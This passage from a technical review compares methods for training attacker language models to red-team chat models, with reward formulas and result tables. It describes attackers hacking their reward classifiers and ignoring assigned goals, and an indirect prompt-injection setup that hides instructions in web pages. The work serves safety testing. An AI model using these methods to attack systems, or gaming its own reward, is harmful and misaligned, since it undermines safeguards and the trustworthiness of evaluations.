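The first two terms are the harm score of the reply $y$ and the KL penalty. The third is the entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks the attacker was unlikely to write. An attack with a probability of 1 in 10 gets a bonus of $2.3\lambda_E$, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets $6.9\lambda_E$.

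The last two terms, the novelty bonuses, compare the new attack $x$ with every attack the attacker has written since training began. $B_{\text{wording}}$ is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ is the negative of the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the earlier attacks. Hong and colleagues write $B_{\text{meaning}}$ as a sum over the earlier attacks, but they also say it is bounded on the same scale as the harm score, which fits an average better than a sum.

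They gave both novelty bonuses a weight of 1, the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.001. Without the novelty bonuses, the same derivation as before gives the best attacker as

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

With these weights, the exponent on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1/11. If the starting model writes one attack nine times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the best attacker writes the first only 1.2 times as often as the second. In theory, the entropy bonus removes most of the starting model's preferences among successful attacks, which the KL penalty alone would preserve.

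But an entropy bonus doesn't take past attacks into account. An attacker that chooses uniformly at random among ten successful attacks has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, in the first round and the same entropy after a hundred rounds, even though it has found nothing new. With a novelty bonus, each repetition makes the ten old attacks more similar to the record of past attacks, so a different attack becomes more rewarding by comparison.

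### Tests with a small attacker

The attacker was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 137 million parameters. In the first task, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more. Another GPT-2 model, trained on film reviews, then continued the text. In the second task, the attacker wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, a version of GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7B, which is about fifty times as large as the attacker. A hate-speech classifier scored the replies. Each method generated 100,000 attacks in the first task and 40,000 in the second, and Hong and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds.

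On the film reviews, the curiosity attacker succeeded about as often as the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and its attacks were more varied in both wording and meaning. On the instruction-following models, it was also more successful, whatever score counted as a success. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks were harder to find in that task, which gave an attacker that explored an advantage. The method also drew replies from Llama-2-7b-chat that a classifier scored as toxic.

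They then tested simpler ways of getting variety on the film-review task:

- Raising the KL weight made the attacks more varied but less successful. No weight they tried matched the curiosity attacker on both.
- Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker choose less probable words more often, increased variety. Even at 2.0, well above the usual 0.7, the attacks were far less varied than the curiosity attacker's.
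- The entropy bonus alone slightly increased success and variety in meaning, but did nothing for variety in wording.
- The wording bonus increased both kinds of variety. Using all three added terms together gave the most variety, with about the same success rate.

These results support the argument for memory, though only on their easiest task. The entropy bonus failed, even though in theory it should have spread the attacker over all the successful texts. A trained attacker learns only from texts it samples, and a small preference for improbable words may never lead it to a different kind of attack.

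Hong and colleagues computed variety over all the attacks from a training run, rather than over attacks from the finished attacker. This measure favors a novelty bonus. An attacker that writes only about cooking in the first week and only about cars in the second leaves a varied record, even though it was narrow at any given time. Testers can use that record as a list of failures, but if they run the finished attacker against another target, they may get only attacks about cars.

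### A diversity term that prevented collapse

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, had already tried a related reward. Their attacker, a larger GPT-2 model, earned one reward for a classifier's confidence that the reply was harmful and another for variety within the current batch of attacks. They measured variety using the cosine distances between the target model's embeddings of the attacks.

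They ran two experiments, each with and without the diversity term. In the first, the attacker tried to get toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the term, 31 percent of the replies were toxic on average, compared with less than 1 percent of the text the target wrote without any prompt. Without the diversity term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words, and none of the replies were toxic. In the second, the attacker tried to get false statements from a version of GPT-3. The researchers couldn't access that model's internal embeddings, so they used a separate text encoder. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

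Hong and colleagues' argument does not predict the first of these collapses, because they describe an attacker that repeats what works, and this one repeated something that didn't work at all. It may have found prompts that fooled the classifier used in training, or stopped exploring before it found a success. Either way, the diversity term made its attacks more successful as well as more varied.

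Even with the diversity term, the attacks narrowed somewhat. Against GPT-3, the prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge a degree of mode collapse. Their term compares attacks only within a batch, so an attacker could write the same varied batch every time without being penalized. Hong and colleagues used this method as a baseline, although they describe it as rewarding variety in the target's replies. In their tests, it produced less varied attacks than the curiosity attacker did.

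### How the bonus fades

Zhao and colleagues worked out why keeping a memory of every past attack also causes a problem. If the bonus depends on the average distance to all earlier attacks, each new attack changes that average less than the one before. An attacker that finds one very unusual attack can repeat it for a long time before the bonus drops much.

For example, suppose an attacker has written 1,000 rather similar attacks and then writes an outlier at a cosine distance of 0.9 from all of them. The bonus is 0.9. If it writes the outlier again, the new copy is at distance 0.9 from the 1,000 old attacks and at distance 0 from the first copy, so the average is $900/1001$, or 0.899. After $n$ copies, the bonus for another one is

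$$\frac{1000\times0.9}{1000+n}$$

Suppose the attacker could instead write something new at a distance of 0.5 from everything so far. Repeating the outlier earns a higher bonus than the new attack until there are 800 copies of the outlier. That threshold would be 8 copies in a history of 10 attacks, and 80,000 in a history of 100,000, the length of Hong and colleagues' longest runs.

Zhao and colleagues prove in general that when an attacker nearly repeats its last attack after $t$ earlier ones, the bonus can fall by at most about $2/(t+1)$, a limit that approaches zero as the history grows. Their plots showed the curiosity attacker's embeddings moving mostly in one direction, as they would expect from an attacker that seeks outliers.

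They fix this by averaging over only the $k$ most similar earlier attacks, with $k=16$. Each new copy of the outlier then has the earlier copies among its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16 copies all the neighbours are copies and the bonus is zero. The table shows the bonus for writing the outlier once more.

| Copies already written | Average over history, 10 other attacks | Average over history, 1,000 other attacks | 16 nearest, 1,000 other attacks |
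|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the nearest-neighbour bonus, the number of repetitions the attacker can get away with no longer depends on how long it has been training.

The measured benefit was smaller than one might expect from this arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues trained three versions of their constrained method, DiveR-CT, with success rates between 68 and 69 percent.

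| Neighbours in the bonus | Vendi score, wording | Vendi score, meaning | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier attacks | 0.896 | 0.117 | 0.411 |
| Nearest 16 | 0.964 | 0.123 | 0.391 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.899 | 0.113 | 0.388 |

The gain in the Vendi score for meaning is within the variation between random seeds. The version that used all earlier attacks had the highest mean cosine distance, as expected, because its bonus rewarded nearly the same quantity. A comparison based on mean cosine distance alone would have favoured the bonus that fades.

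When Zhao and colleagues added the 16-neighbour bonus to the curiosity method, its Vendi score for meaning rose from 0.083 to 0.102 and its success rate rose from 44 to 48 percent. The bonus seems to help the curiosity method more than it helps DiveR-CT, but DiveR-CT still scored higher, at 0.128 with about the same success rate.

### Cancelling the reward for old attacks

A designer can remove the reward for old attacks instead of adding a bonus for new ones. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Defender, a technique that blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered. Repeating a known success then brings no more reward than failing, so the attacker has to keep looking. The paper reports that this made existing reinforcement-learning attackers more successful and their attacks more varied.

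Defender avoids having to weigh novelty against harm, since a harmless attack earns nothing however new it is. But the designer still has to decide when two prompts count as the same. If only an exact match blocks the reward, the attacker can restore it by changing one word. If the match is too loose, the attacker gets no reward for finding a different failure that resembles an old one.

The paper's other technique, Teamplay, trains two attackers together and rewards them for the KL divergence between their output distributions. If one attacker specialises in role-play, the other can earn more reward by using a different approach. But KL divergence depends on the probabilities of exact texts, so two attackers that make identical requests would have a very large divergence if one always ended with a full stop and the other with a question mark. The method also gives each attacker only one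 other model to differ from, and doesn't directly reward either for varying its own attacks.

Retraining the target also cancels the reward for old attacks, and Tava's newer runs suggest that this helps preserve diversity. After 12 updates, the attacker retained 89 percent of its initial diversity when Tava retrained the target after every second update, compared with 50 percent when the target never changed. Retraining delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it, since the attacks still narrowed as training continued. Tava ran each version only once and gave neither attacker a novelty bonus.

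### Bonuses for new topics

An attacker can vary its words and sentences while always asking for the same kind of harm. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng et al., 2025) illustrates this with attacks on GPT-4o. An attacker trained only for toxicity wrote mostly about hackers, and one trained with CALM, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar tokens, wrote mostly about assassins. CALM's attacks had more varied wording than the first attacker's (0.21 against 0.15 on the paper's scale) but less varied topics (0.01 against 0.02).

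Their solution is to base the bonus on a safety classifier's embedding. A safety classifier has to recognise what kind of harm a text involves, so its embedding should separate harms better than a general sentence encoder's does. They passed each attack and its reply through Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small classifier from Meta, and measured the distance to the nearest neighbours in its embedding space.

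To check the measure, they used existing attacks built from templates. Some sets applied one template to many harmful topics, and others applied many templates to one topic. A measure of topic diversity should score the first kind higher.

| Set of attacks | Distance by sentence encoder | Distance by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

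The sentence encoder mostly ranked them in the wrong order, so an attacker rewarded for the encoder's distances would benefit from repeating the same request in new templates. Llama Guard ranked them correctly. But DuoGuard, another safety classifier, gave overlapping ranges, 0.11 to 0.15 for the first kind and 0.10 to 0.17 for the second, so not every safety classifier is suitable.

Ding and colleagues combine toxicity and topic novelty with a harmonic mean:

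$$H(a,b)=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

An attack that scores 0.9 for toxicity and 0.1 for topic novelty gets their harmonic mean, 0.18, so the attacker gains most by improving whichever score is lower. Without this combination, the diversity scores outweighed toxicity and fluency. Variety in wording and sentence meaning only has to pass a threshold. Once the harmonic mean of those two scores exceeds 0.4, they no longer affect the reward, which is similar to how Zhao and colleagues wanted to treat harm.

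Among the earlier methods that Ding and colleagues tested, those with higher success rates had less varied topics, whereas variety in wording and sentences had no clear relation to success. RedTopic improved both success rate and topic variety. Its successful attacks were spread more evenly over 12 categories of harm than those of the other attackers that chose their own topics, with 21 percent higher entropy. The researchers also report that it finds 50 percent more distinct topic-level vulnerabilities in 100 attempts. However, that figure comes from a score that adds up distances between successful attacks rather than counting vulnerabilities, and RedTopic was trained on the same kind of distance. The spread over categories is better evidence of wider coverage.

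The novelty bonus may not account for all of the variety. RedTopic gives its attacker a short text from Reddit each time and rewards the attacker when the target's reply stays close to that text. Removing this reward raised the success rate but made the topics less varied. Some of the variety therefore came from thousands of posts written by ordinary people.

### Bonuses for new cells

Another way to reward new kinds of failure is to draw up a grid in advance, with categories of harm on one axis and tactics on the other, and give a bonus for the first success in each cell. Two students tried this in a Stanford course project. Their attacker and target were both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model assigned each three-turn conversation to one of 100 cells. They trained each attacker on 500 conversations and tested it on 500 more.

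| Reward | Attack success rate | Cells with a success |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 91.4% | 24 |
| Bonus, weight 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 |
| Bonus, weight 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 |
| Bonus, weight 0.5, with a penalty for overused cells | 85.6% | 32 |

Each version had only one training run, so chance may explain much of the difference between them, and the drop at a weight of 0.3 looks more like a failed run than an effect of the bonus. At some other weights, adding the penalty ruined training. These results are weak evidence that a cell bonus helps and hardly any evidence about which weight to use.

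The project provides more evidence about how a finished attacker differs from its training history. Without the penalty, every finished attacker succeeded in 6 to 17 fewer cells than it had during training. A bonus for first successes encourages this, because it rewards the attacker for reaching a cell but not for being able to reach it again. After the first success in a cell, only the ordinary reward for success remains there, so the attacker can return to the tactic it uses most. The penalty for overused cells continues to discourage that return.

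A cell also combines a tactic with a failure class, so ten cells could represent ten failure classes or one failure class reached by ten tactics. With a weight of 0.9, the attacker's successes fell more often in two of the ten categories of harm, so its count of 28 cells overstates the range of failures it found.

### Whether variety costs toxicity

Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *ToxiPrompt* that attackers face a persistent trade-off between novelty and toxicity. Novelty bonuses spread the attacker's effort over unfamiliar prompts, many of which draw only mild replies, while maximising toxicity keeps the attacker near prompts that already work.

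The researchers separate the two aims into stages. In the first, the attacker earns reward only for attacks that differ in wording and meaning from others in the batch. In the second, it also earns reward for the most toxic of several replies to each attack. A KL penalty initially keeps it close to the varied attacker from the first stage, then weakens. They select the final model by the harmonic mean of its diversity and toxicity scores.

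The target was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the table compares ToxiPrompt with three earlier methods.

| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity method | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GFlowNet, two-stage | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

The table shows little trade-off. The methods with more varied wording also drew more toxic replies, and the curiosity method did worst on both. Perhaps its weights didn't suit this target, as happened when Zhao and colleagues applied the method to newer chat models, so its poor result doesn't show that seeking novelty necessarily reduces toxic replies.

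Three human annotators also rated 20 of each method's 30 most harmful examples and found ToxiPrompt's replies the most harmful. But Lee and Lee reported diversity only in wording. Their Self-BLEU of 0.030 means that the attacks share few phrases, but the attacks could still all be requests for the same thing. Lee and Lee also trained their attacker on thousands of prompts from human red-teamers, so some of its variety could have come from those prompts.

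### Choosing the distance and the weight

The main objection to novelty bonuses is that they widen the search only along the dimension their distance metric measures. In the earlier recipe assistant example, requests about soups, breads and cakes are far apart in a sentence encoder's embedding space, so an attacker could collect a novelty bonus on each while the assistant made the same mistake with cups every time. Hong and colleagues printed nine of the curiosity attacker's successes against Dolly. The nine differ in wording, but at least five are about sex. Beutel and colleagues, who used the curiosity method as a baseline, changed the diversity signal to focus on the style of the attack, which addresses repeated tactics but not repeated failure classes.

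Choosing the weight of the novelty bonus is also difficult. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but they warn that the right ones may depend on the model and the task, and that novelty can outweigh the main reward if its weight is too high. They suggest a training method that secures the main reward first and maximises novelty only afterwards.

Sometimes no weight on the novelty bonus works. In the table below, a toxicity classifier scores three attacks, and the attacker has already elicited many insults. The reward is the harm score plus the weighted novelty bonus.

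| Attack | Harm score | Novelty | Reward, weight 1 | Reward, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws another insult | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Draws a phone number | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Harmless question about gardening | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

With a weight of 1, another insult earns the attacker the most reward. With a weight of 2, the phone number earns the most, but a question about gardening earns almost as much, and harmless questions are far easier to come up with. If the judge instead gave the leaked phone number a harm score of 1, a weight of 1 would be enough, because the leak would earn 1.90, well above both the insult and the gardening question.

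Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced their toxicity classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more categories of harm. DiveR-CT then found cybersecurity failures for the first time. The curiosity method, also trained with Llama Guard 2 and with its own novelty bonus, found none.

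## The claim that variety must come from assigned goals

A novelty bonus rewards an attacker for moving away from its earlier attacks but leaves the direction to the attacker. Beutel et al. and Padmakumar et al. each draw up a list of goals before training, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime or give out someone's address, and train one attacker to pursue whichever goal it receives.

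Beutel and colleagues split the work this way because an untrained language model can easily write hundreds of different goals, but the attacks it writes for them almost always fail. Reinforcement learning makes attacks succeed but also makes them alike. If the list of goals already makes the attacks varied, training only has to make them succeed.

### How an assigned goal changes the comparison

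Assigning goals also changes which attacks are compared with each other. Suppose a judge scores insults between 0.6 and 0.9 and leaked phone numbers between 0.02 and 0.05. If the attacker picks its own goals, a group of 16 attacks may contain eight of each. Every leak then scores below the group's average, so the update makes leaks rarer.

If all 16 attacks have the same assigned goal, GRPO compares a leak only with other attempts at a leak. When half the attempts score 0.02 and half score 0.05, they get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as in a group of insults split between 0.6 and 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation was harmful when it enlarged meaningless differences between successes, but here it keeps the training signal for leaks as strong as for insults, even though the judge underrates leaks.

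This only works if the attacker can't earn reward with the wrong failure. Under a general toxicity score, an attack that elicits an insult would earn 0.9 in the leak group too, and the attacker would learn to seek insults regardless of its instructions. The goal therefore has to affect the reward as well as the instructions.

### A separate criterion for every goal

Beutel and colleagues gave each goal its own yes/no criterion. For one task, they generated goals by showing OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a few examples and asking for 200 more at a time. For the other, they had a language model turn each conversation in a public collection, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, into a goal and a criterion. The criterion specifies the offence, so a reply about a different crime should not count.

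The attacker's instructions contain the goal and an example attack, which usually fails. The reward is the product of the success, similarity, novelty and length terms described earlier. For unsafe replies, half of the success term comes from the criterion and half from a general moderation classifier.

The similarity term keeps the attack near the example in the instructions. It takes the cosine similarity $c$ between the two embeddings and computes

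$$R_{\text{similarity}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(c-0.75)}}$$

A similarity of 0.65 gives 0.27, 0.75 gives 0.5 and 0.85 gives 0.73. The examples differ from goal to goal, so if an attacker sends the same popular attack every time, that attack will have a low similarity to most of them.

When the terms are multiplied, one term near zero wipes out the signal from all the others. Beutel and colleagues found that this harmed training, so they kept the length term, which they considered the least important, at 0.5 or above.

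### Novelty in style alone

The novelty term applies when the attacker makes several attempts at the same goal. After each attempt, the program reports whether it succeeded and prompts for a different attack, and the attacker can see its previous attempts. Each of the five attempts in training is rewarded separately, so the attacker has no incentive to waste an early attempt to make a later one look novel.

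Ordinary embedding distance is a poor measure of variety here because all five attempts pursue the same goal. They will look similar even if their tactics differ, and the easiest way for an attempt to look different is to pursue a different goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore tried to remove the goal from the embedding before comparing attacks.

They collect the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a batch and find the directions that these embeddings span. A matrix $P$ projects any embedding onto those directions, and subtracting the projection leaves the part they treat as style:

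$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-\phi(x)P$$

The raw novelty of attempt $x_T$ is then 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier attempt:

$$1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big)$$

A toy embedding with four coordinates shows the effect. The first two coordinates describe the goal, and the last two describe the style. The first attempt is $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6,\,0)$.

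| Second attempt | Embedding | Novelty, whole embedding | Novelty, style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, new style | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 1 |
| New goal, same style | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0 |

When the reward uses the whole embedding, the attacker earns more by changing the subject, whereas projecting the goal out rewards it more for changing its approach. Real embeddings don't fully separate goals from style, and the example attacks have styles of their own, so the projection probably removes some of the style along with the goals.

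The program then rescales novelty within each batch. It subtracts the batch's mean, divides by the standard deviation plus 0.1 and applies another S-shaped curve, so an attack of average novelty always gets 0.5. The added 0.1 keeps the attacker from earning almost the full reward for a trivial change when all the attacks are nearly alike. If the standard deviation is 0.01, an attack one standard deviation above the mean gets about 0.61, but it would get 0.99 without the 0.1.

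### Results on safety policies

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. They trained on 5,000 goals, then gave each attacker ten attempts at each of 654 new goals. An attack counted as successful if the moderation classifier scored the reply above 0.5. Diversity is the mean cosine distance between attacks, and style diversity is the same measure after removing the goal directions. The table gives the average and spread over three training runs.

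| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Per-goal criteria and example similarity | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| The same, with several attempts | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
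| Several attempts, novelty in style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

The per-goal attackers kept most of the success of plain reinforcement learning and were five to seven times as diverse. Rewarding several different attempts added some diversity, but with only three runs each, the differences among the last three rows are uncertain. The curiosity method's runs disagreed widely, with a spread of 0.42, and its success was high on the first attempt and then dropped. Beutel and colleagues also used a slightly different version of this method, comparing its attacks only with the last ten batches, whereas Hong and colleagues had used the whole history.

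None of the trained attackers produced attacks as diverse as the untrained one's. An attacker that followed its instructions should produce attacks about as varied as its assigned goals, but the trained attackers' were much less varied.

### An attacker that ignored its assignment

The success rates in the table count any unsafe reply. Beutel and colleagues got very different results when they counted only replies that met the criterion for the assigned goal.

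| Attacker | Any unsafe reply | Assigned goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0 |
| Curiosity method | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Per-goal criteria and example similarity | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Both versions with several attempts | 0.86 and 0.79 | 0.03 |

Even the most obedient attacker missed its goal 85 percent of the time. It had mostly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier.

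This is unsurprising because the success term averages the two scores. An attack that draws a generally offensive reply, with a moderation score of 0.95 and a criterion score of 0, earns 0.475. An attack on the assigned goal might earn 1 when it works and nothing when it fails, so it is the better choice only if it works more than 47.5 percent of the time. At the start, almost nothing worked. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the four main terms to prevent this kind of substitution, but allowed it inside the success term by averaging. They mention multiplying the two scores as an alternative, which would have given the off-goal attack zero but might also have left the attacker with very little reward to learn from early on.

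The drop from 0.15 to 0.03 with several attempts may have a related cause. Only the first attempt earns reward for staying close to the example, so on later attempts only half of the success term keeps the attacker on its goal.

The other experiment supports this explanation. The attacker hid instructions in web pages to make the target do something irrelevant to the user's request, such as include a particular link. No general classifier can recognise such a failure, because the same reply might be appropriate for another user, so the success term consisted only of the per-goal criterion. The attackers trained on 4,664 goals and were tested on attacks through the outputs of software tools, which their training had not included. The untrained attacker succeeded 2 percent of the time with a diversity of 0.23. The three trained versions succeeded 32 to 42 percent of the time with diversities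 of 0.20 or 0.21, only slightly lower. Their style diversity fell more, from 0.78 to between 0.50 and 0.62, so assigned goals preserved variety in what the attackers asked for better than variety in how they asked.

### Similarity to what

On the safety task, Beutel and colleagues also trained attackers with one part of the reward removed, running each version only once. The per-goal criterion alone did not make the attacks more diverse, and the result looked much like plain reinforcement learning. The similarity term alone increased diversity considerably.

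Rewarding similarity produces varied attacks when the examples are varied. Each attack has to resemble its own example, and the examples came from thousands of conversations with different people. If every set of instructions had contained the same example, the same reward term would have pulled every attack toward a single text. The Reddit posts that Ding and colleagues used were a comparable source of variety.

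This somewhat weakens the case for criteria. On this task, the measured variety came mainly from human-written examples. The system for judging each goal contributed little because the attacker had an easier way to earn reward.

### Twenty-one goals

Padmakumar and colleagues removed that easier way by not using a general safety score. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for known weaknesses, and used 15 for training. Twelve of these concern offensive or sexual language, such as insults, threats and slurs. The other three are to make the target disregard its instructions, produce software product keys, and produce the harmless codes used to test antivirus programs. They kept six more goals out of training, all involving code: malware, exploits for a template engine, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs in three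 languages that rely on nonexistent packages.

For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes/no questions that the judge used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 sets of instructions. The best-performing reward was −0.2 for output with no readable attack, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one. Once the attacker has learned the required format, this is a pass/fail reward. Before that, it gives the attacker something to learn from even when every attack in a group fails.

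The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On the training goals, the version that did best in validation succeeded 85 percent of the time, up from 33.9 percent before training. Its success rate on the held-out goals rose from 20.9 to 29.4 percent, and a version trained against a different target reached 37.8 percent. Success on some held-out goals peaked before the end of training, while success on the training goals was still rising. This suggests the attacker was beginning to specialise in the training goals.

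The held-out figures are rough. They come from garak's automatic detectors instead of the judge, and for some goals both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the generated instructions didn't match what the detector checked for.

Reinforcement learning did not add variety by itself. Successful attacks from the untrained attacker were, on average, slightly more diverse than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. The attackers usually followed the example and the disguise in their instructions, so the seeds the large model wrote carried over into the attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues preserved variety much as Beutel and colleagues did, by putting it into the instructions.

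### One goal at a time

Before this, Padmakumar and colleagues trained separate attackers on single goals, with garak's detectors supplying the reward directly. These attackers wrote simpler attacks and hacked the reward more often. Some copied the example in their instructions. On the malware goal, the detector only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to earn the reward by asking for a vaguely described security script.

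The attackers trained on many goals showed no significant reward hacking, but no experiment isolated the cause. The number of goals may have helped, since a trick that fools one criterion is unlikely to fool fifteen. The researchers also replaced the detectors with a judge that assessed each reply using five questions, and gave the attackers more detailed instructions. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

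They also tried a diversity term that rewarded the attacker for low average similarity to a set of reference attacks written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the term slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out goals, and it made successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded.

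The reference set never changes, which may be part of the problem. An attacker could find one text far from all the references and repeat it forever without losing the bonus. This is worse than the fading bonus that Zhao and colleagues analysed, where copies at least accumulated in the history. The weights are also uncertain, because the appendix gives the reward for a success in these runs as 0.2, while the main text gives 1. If 0.2 is correct, an equally weighted diversity term could easily have mattered more than success.

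Beutel and colleagues rewarded closeness to varied examples, using a different one for each goal, which gave the attacker a specific target each time. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded distance from a fixed set of examples, which only discouraged attacks similar to those examples without indicating what to try instead.

### Keeping the best attack in each category

Testers can also enforce variety outside the reward, by deciding which attacks to keep. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with ten categories of risk on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective attack found so far for that combination. This approach, known as quality-diversity search, comes from evolutionary computing, where the grid is called an archive.

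Their program does not train the attacker. It repeats the following steps about 2,000 times:

1. Pick a stored attack at random, and pick a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit the new cell's risk category, then its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the attack it came from.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the attack already in that cell.
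5. Keep whichever attack drew the more harmful reply.

An attack that elicits a leaked phone number never competes with one that elicits an insult, because they belong in different cells. The judge's ranking matters only within a cell, so the best leak stays in its cell even if the judge scores all leaks far too low.

In the finished grids, about 92 percent of cells held successful attacks against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent did against two less cautious models. Samvelyan and colleagues found fewer successes when they rewrote each attack only within its own cell, or started from scratch every time, instead of moving attacks between cells. An attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only a small change to work for another.

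That same ease of transfer can make a full grid misleading. The categories overlap, so nearly identical attacks can fill many cells, and a grid of 100 successes may represent only one weakness. When the researchers turned off the wording check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, which means the attacks shared much more of their wording.

### Training attackers to fill a grid

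Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined such a grid with trained attackers. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. At each step the program assigns a cell with category $c$ and style $s$, and an attack $x$ that draws reply $y$ earns

$$R(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;h(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $h$ is a safety classifier's probability that the exchange is unsafe, and the other two factors are the probabilities that it belongs to the assigned category and that the attack has the assigned style.

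This product closes the gap in Beutel and colleagues' reward. Suppose the assigned cell is privacy and role-play. A role-play attack that draws an insult might have a harm score of 0.9 but only a 2 percent probability of being in the privacy category. With a style probability of 0.9, its reward is 0.016. A leak with a harm score of 0.05, a category probability of 0.9 and the same style probability has a reward of 0.041. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward for the leak, even though the classifier scores it as barely harmful.

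Wang and colleagues trained four GPT-2 attackers on different styles, periodically assigning each one the styles it already produced most often. Bullwinkel and colleagues later suggested this approach of training an attacker on explicitly assigned strategies. Wang and colleagues also stored successful attacks separately for each cell, so that common kinds couldn't crowd out rare ones, and used GFlowNet training to teach the attackers from the stored attacks.

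The table shows the share of cells that each method filled against three small chat models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sample attacks, no assigned cell | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Imitation of sample attacks, with assigned cells | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Samvelyan and colleagues' grid search | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
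| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The second row is the best evidence here for assigning goals. An attacker trained only to imitate sample attacks, with no reward for success, filled 9 to 15 percentage points more of the grid when its instructions named a cell. It matched or beat the GFlowNet attacker, which was fully trained but without assigned cells.

The low figures for the grid search seem inconsistent with the nearly full grids that Samvelyan and colleagues reported. But Samvelyan and colleagues filed each attack under the cell they had requested, while Wang and colleagues used classifiers to assign attacks to cells. Many attacks probably didn't match the cell requested.

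These percentages count a cell as filled once any attack falls into it, even if the target's reply was harmless, so they don't measure how many classes of failure were found. The original benchmark prompts filled 12 percent of the grid against Gemma, with an average harm score of about 0.12 per filled cell. The trained attackers (plain reinforcement learning, the GFlowNet and the full method) all averaged around 0.7 per filled cell against Llama. The full method's advantage there came from reaching more cells, as the attacks it kept were no more harmful on average. Since each category has 11 cells, an attacker that fills 58 percent of the grid has reached at least nine of the 14 categories and may have reached them all.

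The test also favours the method in one respect. Wang and colleagues scored the attackers on the cells they filled, and the other trained attackers had no reward for filling them. The method stayed ahead when a different model relabelled the styles. But the risk categories and harm scores came from the same classifier that had supplied the reward, and no second classifier checked them.

Wang and colleagues' program keeps assigning every cell as a goal, so the reward for reaching a cell never runs out. The Stanford students' bonus did run out, because it was only for first successes.

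### Failures that nobody listed

The obvious objection is that a list of goals contains only what the testers thought of. For the recipe assistant, they might list measuring in cups and suggesting beef. An attacker that achieved both goals would cover the whole list, but the testers might never learn that the assistant also recommends undercooking kidney beans, which can make people ill.

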